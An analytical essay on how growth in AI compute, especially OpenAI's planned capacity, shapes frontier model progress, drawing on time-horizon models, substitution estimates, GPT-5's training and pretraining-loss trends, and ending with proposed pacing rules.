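OpenAI's targets imply that its growth will slow sharply after 2027. Its power capacity would grow from 12 gigawatts to 30 in three years, or about 36% a year, after growing 2.5-fold in each of the two years before. If efficiency keeps improving by 30% a year, compute would grow about 1.8-fold a year, to roughly 100 million H100e at the end of 2030. Research compute would grow more slowly if customers took a growing share of the total. If research's share fell from a half to a third over those three years, research compute would grow about 1.5-fold a year.

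This conflicts with the headroom argument. If the world's stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would reach about 1.9 billion H100e at the end of 2030, and OpenAI's 100 million would be 5% of it. OpenAI's share would have halved since 2025 instead of growing to take the rest of the market. I don't think either number is reliable. For the world's stock to grow that fast for five years, spending on chips would have to double every year, which is much faster than the recent trend. OpenAI's 30 gigawatts is a plan from April 2026, and the company has raised its spending target since then.

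The targets for the next two years deserve more weight, because OpenAI has to order that capacity well in advance. Epoch AI cites third-party forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. OpenAI would then need to roughly double its capacity in 2027 to reach 12 gigawatts.

Delays are the most obvious risk to that. OpenAI has contracts with Oracle for 6 gigawatts, most of which is still under development, and a deal with Amazon that includes 2 gigawatts of Trainium chips, according to 鲍 and 张. They also cite Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that supply covers only about 70% of demand. Politics may also cause delays. Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) reports that OpenAI was discussing whether to revise its capacity expectations for 2027 after candidates who favour restrictions on data centres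 won seats in the November elections. If the company ended 2027 with 9 gigawatts instead of 12, its fleet would be close to the 11 million H100e of the slowest case, and customers would probably still want more than it could serve.

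## How much would a slowdown in compute slow frontier development?

If research compute grew half as fast as it does now, frontier progress would probably slow by a quarter to a half. The size of the slowdown depends mostly on how much algorithms would keep improving without the extra chips. OpenAI's GPT-5 was a better model that came from a smaller final training run, but OpenAI's research compute nearly doubled in the year GPT-5 came out.

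### Three routes from compute to progress

Compute improves models through larger training runs, more experiments and more agents doing research.

Larger training runs have the most predictable effect. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that ten times as much training compute multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8 if the algorithms stay the same.

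Experiments improve the algorithms, so a training run of a given size produces a better model. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how fast this happens. Epoch AI finds that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain a year. Dario Amodei guesses about fourfold a year, and a study based on the prices of open models gives threefold.

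Agents can write code, run experiments and propose ideas. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent, found changes that cut the time to train a language model by 1% (Whitfill and Wu, 2025, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*). Agents need chips to run on and more chips for the experiments they start. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore treats human labour, experimental compute, inference compute and training compute as four separate bottlenecks, since a developer with plenty of one can still be short of another.

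### Why flat spending does not stop growth

Chips bought this year still work next year, so the stock keeps growing even if purchases stop rising. Suppose the stock starts at 1 unit and buyers add 1.5 units every year. The stock grows 2.5-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.4-fold in the third. If each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year, the stock grows faster than this under flat spending.

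| Year | Stock, same computing power added each year | Growth | Stock, same spending each year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | | 1.0 | |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 times | 2.5 | 2.5 times |
| 2 | 4.0 | 1.6 times | 4.5 | 1.8 times |
| 3 | 5.5 | 1.4 times | 7.0 | 1.6 times |

The example is close to the real situation worldwide, since expected chip sales in 2026 are about 1.65 times the total sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI points out that even a company with a fixed number of chips could keep training new models.

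Flat spending is much worse for a developer that rents its chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Its yearly bill covers only that year's use of the chips, so if the bill stays flat, its fleet grows only as fast as rental prices fall, perhaps 30% a year. If the two companies' bills stopped growing, their fleets would go from roughly quadrupling to barely growing within a year, while the world's stock of chips was still expanding.

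### How time horizons would respond

Whitfill and colleagues built a simple model of the link between compute and time horizons. A model's horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, and algorithms improve at a rate set by the growth of experimental compute. With their estimates filled in, the result is

growth in time horizon = 0.454 × (growth in training compute + 0.95 × growth in experimental compute)

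where growth is the number of doublings a year. If both kinds of compute quadruple every year (two doublings), the horizon doubles about 1.8 times a year, or once every seven months. METR measured the same rate between 2019 and 2025. If both kinds of compute only double each year, the horizon takes 14 months to double.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Members of each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute, so if the model is right, the horizon should rise by the same proportion each time compute doubles. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation within them, and 95% after a correction for runs with too little data for their size. But the trend flattened slightly at the highest levels of compute, and the researchers inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks instead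 of measuring them.

If compute growth slows from about 2028, as in OpenAI's 2025 spending plans, the same model implies that AI systems would reach a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay grows from four years to seven if the systems have to succeed 80% of the time, because they reach that standard later and more of their progress happens after compute growth slows. If the flattening at the top of the line is real, the delays are longer, and a one-week horizon would come seven years late instead of two.

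OpenAI has raised its spending plans since then, so the slowdown may start later than the forecast assumed. Horizons have also exceeded the old trend. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, could work for at least 16 hours. A working month of about 167 hours is 3.4 doublings beyond that. At the old pace, those doublings would take two years, so the one-month horizon would arrive in 2028. Faster compute growth may partly explain why horizons have exceeded the trend, since Anthropic's fleet grew almost sixfold in 2025.

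#### A range for the slowdown

The model's most doubtful assumption is that algorithms improve only through experimental compute. If algorithms instead improved at the same rate regardless of compute, a slowdown would affect only the size of training runs. The table compares the two assumptions for a fall in compute growth from fourfold to twofold a year.

| What happens to algorithms | Slowdown in the growth of time horizons |
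|---|---|
| They keep improving 3.5-fold a year | 26% |
| They keep improving 1.9-fold a year | 34% |
| They depend on experiments and on research staff, who increase 1.6-fold a year | 43% |
| They depend on experiments alone | 50% |

Whitfill and colleagues calculate the 3.5-fold rate from their own data, with a 95% interval from about twofold to 37-fold. The 1.9-fold rate comes from Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models with the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about a millionth of a run of 10²⁵, and frontier developers may have found better methods that they haven't published.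 *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* puts the gain at only 1.6-fold a year when the data and model size stay fixed.

The same arithmetic applies when customers take a larger share of the chips. In the earlier example, the fleet quadruples in a year while research's share of it falls from half to a third. Under the assumption in the table's last row, progress that year would be 29% slower than with a constant share. Once the share stops falling, research compute grows as fast as the fleet again and progress returns to its old pace, but it remains behind where it would have been with a constant share.

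### Can researchers replace compute?

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between research labour and research compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. A value above 1 means a company with plenty of labour can manage with relatively little compute. Below 1, more of one can only partly make up for a shortage of the other, and at 0, extra labour adds nothing without extra compute.

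One study used yearly data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to measure how much the companies increased compute per employee as compute became much cheaper relative to wages. The response was large, with an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so labour and compute looked like good substitutes.

Frontier models keep getting bigger, so an experiment near the frontier takes more compute each year. A second version of the calculation accounts for this by measuring compute as the number of such experiments a company can run, and the elasticity falls to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

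The data can't settle which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and many of the yearly wages are estimated from job advertisements and similar sources. The biggest problem is that Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, the number of frontier experiments is research compute divided by training compute, so the assumption gives it the same value for every company in every year. The near-zero result is therefore almost no evidence of how companies traded experiments against staff. The 1:3 ratio is also hard to reconcile with the finding that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute.

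The table shows research output under each elasticity, assuming that labour and compute start out equally important. Output starts at 1.

| Elasticity | Half the compute, same labour | Same compute, ten times the labour | Half the compute, ten times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 0.73 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.8 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 |

Halving compute reduces research output by 27 to 50% whatever the elasticity, so the immediate loss from a compute shortage is fairly predictable. The elasticity matters much more for whether a developer can recover by adding agents. At an elasticity of 2.58, ten times the labour more than makes up for the lost compute, but at 0 the extra labour doesn't help. The agents also run on the developer's chips, so they would take some of the remaining compute away from experiments.

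An elasticity above 1 is also nearly required for a "software-only intelligence explosion", in which AI researchers improve AI ever faster on a fixed stock of chips. Below 1, it would happen only if each improvement in algorithms made the next one easier to find, even with a constant number of human researchers. Whitfill and Wu consider that condition implausible.

### GPT-5, a better model from a smaller run

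OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5's final training run very likely used less compute than that of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier that year. Until then, each new generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before.

Before September 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. New reinforcement-learning methods then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. If pretraining costs $200 million and post-training costs $2 million, tripling pretraining costs another $400 million, while tripling post-training costs another $4 million. Epoch AI estimates that developers using the new methods could match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining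 compute.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch AI thinks it didn't because post-training a model that large would have taken more experiments than OpenAI had the time and compute for while Anthropic was ahead of it in coding.

GPT-5 is therefore weak evidence that progress doesn't depend on compute. OpenAI's research compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so the smaller final run came out of a much larger research effort. The saving in training compute was also temporary. Post-training compute was growing about tenfold every four months, a rate that would take it from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months. After that, tripling post-training compute would roughly double total training compute.

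Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would need more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not published compute figures for its later models, so outsiders can't check this directly. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, scores rose from 150 for GPT-5 to 155 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and 159 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026.

### The fall in pretraining loss

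Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any post-training. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over all the tokens (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). This average is also called log-perplexity, and a lower value means better predictions.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of this measure back to GPT-3.5 (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main values as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. At these values, the models typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47% respectively.

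*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR, leaving out an internal model. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the old rate and less than one at the new rate.

Changes in loss are difficult to explain by compute alone. OpenAI's compute fleet grew about fourfold a year in both 2024 and 2025, but its models' loss hardly changed. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, or between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5. The large gains came between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

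One explanation is that OpenAI had a backlog of compute and ideas. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous LessWrong thread, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had fixed its problems, it could apply that research on a computing fleet that had grown many times larger. On this account, compute still drives the gains, but they arrive in bursts when a developer learns how to use it.

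The other explanation for the 2026 gains is that AI has begun to speed up the research itself. Pachocki says AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, but that is a forecast. The 2026 gains fit gw's simpler account well enough that they are poor evidence for automated research.

The measure has weaknesses. OpenAI calculates it on a small set of its own code, which it keeps out of training, so a model trained on more code might score better without being better at much else. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect comparisons between older and newer models. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

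Loss also captures little of what happens after pretraining. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. The reverse may have happened in 2026, when the trend in loss broke but two capability indices showed no matching break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. So a sevenfold acceleration in loss improvement does not mean capabilities are improving seven times as fast.

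### Is compute the limit, or research?

Epoch AI calls the scaling of compute the key physical trend behind frontier progress, and much of the evidence fits that view. GPT-5 needed more experiments even though its final training run was smaller, and the 2026 gains may have needed the compute that OpenAI had added in the meantime. Even AI 2027, which imagines a million superhuman AI researchers at work by late 2027, allocates nearly six times as much compute to their experiments as to running the researchers.

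The argument that ideas drive progress relies on progress having sped up when compute growth did not. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that its index grew 90% faster after April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. The blog *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that this acceleration happened separately at each company. OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024 and Anthropic's by a similar amount in late 2025, and large-scale reinforcement learning could have caused both. If so, Anthropic's later speed-up is not evidence that coding agents were accelerating its research, as many people assumed. But reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, so this idea made chips more valuable.

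Agents are getting better at research tasks. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI systems can reproduce a paper's results from its code and data, scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum 15 months later. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic's constraint then became human review of Claude's code. If writing code is 40% of the work and becomes instant, the whole process is only 1.7 times as fast, because the other 60% takes as long as before. METR (2026) notes that AI's contributions to research are hard to compare with human effort, and that published examples are biased towards successes.

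Formal models don't resolve the question either, because they tend to assume part of the answer. Whitfill and colleagues assume that experimental compute is the only input to better algorithms, which rules out an intelligence explosion driven by AI systems doing research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) works out when AI labour can replace human labour, but by design it leaves out shortages of training and experimental compute.

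On present evidence, compute seems to be the tighter limit for the next year or two. A developer that lost half its research chips would have to run fewer experiments at once, and no one has yet shown that agents could make up for the loss. This could change quickly if agents learned to choose experiments much better than people do.

### What pacing rules would do to compute

Research could also slow down while compute was plentiful, if developers agreed to hold back their models. Pachocki proposes that developers use loss to pace themselves. As Kaplan (2026) describes the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wants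 to collaborate on shared measures but thinks loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Such limits could take effect soon. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. Getting there from 0.76 would take five or six months at the 2026 rate, or about three years at the earlier rate.

A limit on loss alone would free little compute for customers. The imaginary developer uses 50 units of compute for research and 45 for customers. If final training runs take a tenth of its research compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, stopping them would free 5 units and increase the compute for customers by 11%. If the rule also stopped the large experiments behind those runs and freed 30 units in total, the compute for customers could grow by two thirds. During a shortage like that of spring 2026, customers would probably use all the freed compute, and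 the developer would earn more even though its models had stopped improving.

The developer might prefer to keep the chips for research. According to Lorica, Anthropic is concerned that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems and doesn't show up in loss. Anthropic is also concerned that developers could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. Under a limit on compute, developers could still improve their algorithms while using the same number of chips, so one METR employee prefers loss to compute as a measure.

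Developers' compute could also keep growing during a pause. If the fleet kept quadrupling every year, it would double during a six-month pause, and the first training run afterwards could be twice as large. OpenAI's fast gains in 2026, after two years of little progress in pretraining, may be an example of this. A pacing rule that let fleets grow freely would therefore delay more capable models by less than the length of the pause, unless the monitoring milestones took longer to reach than the developers expected.
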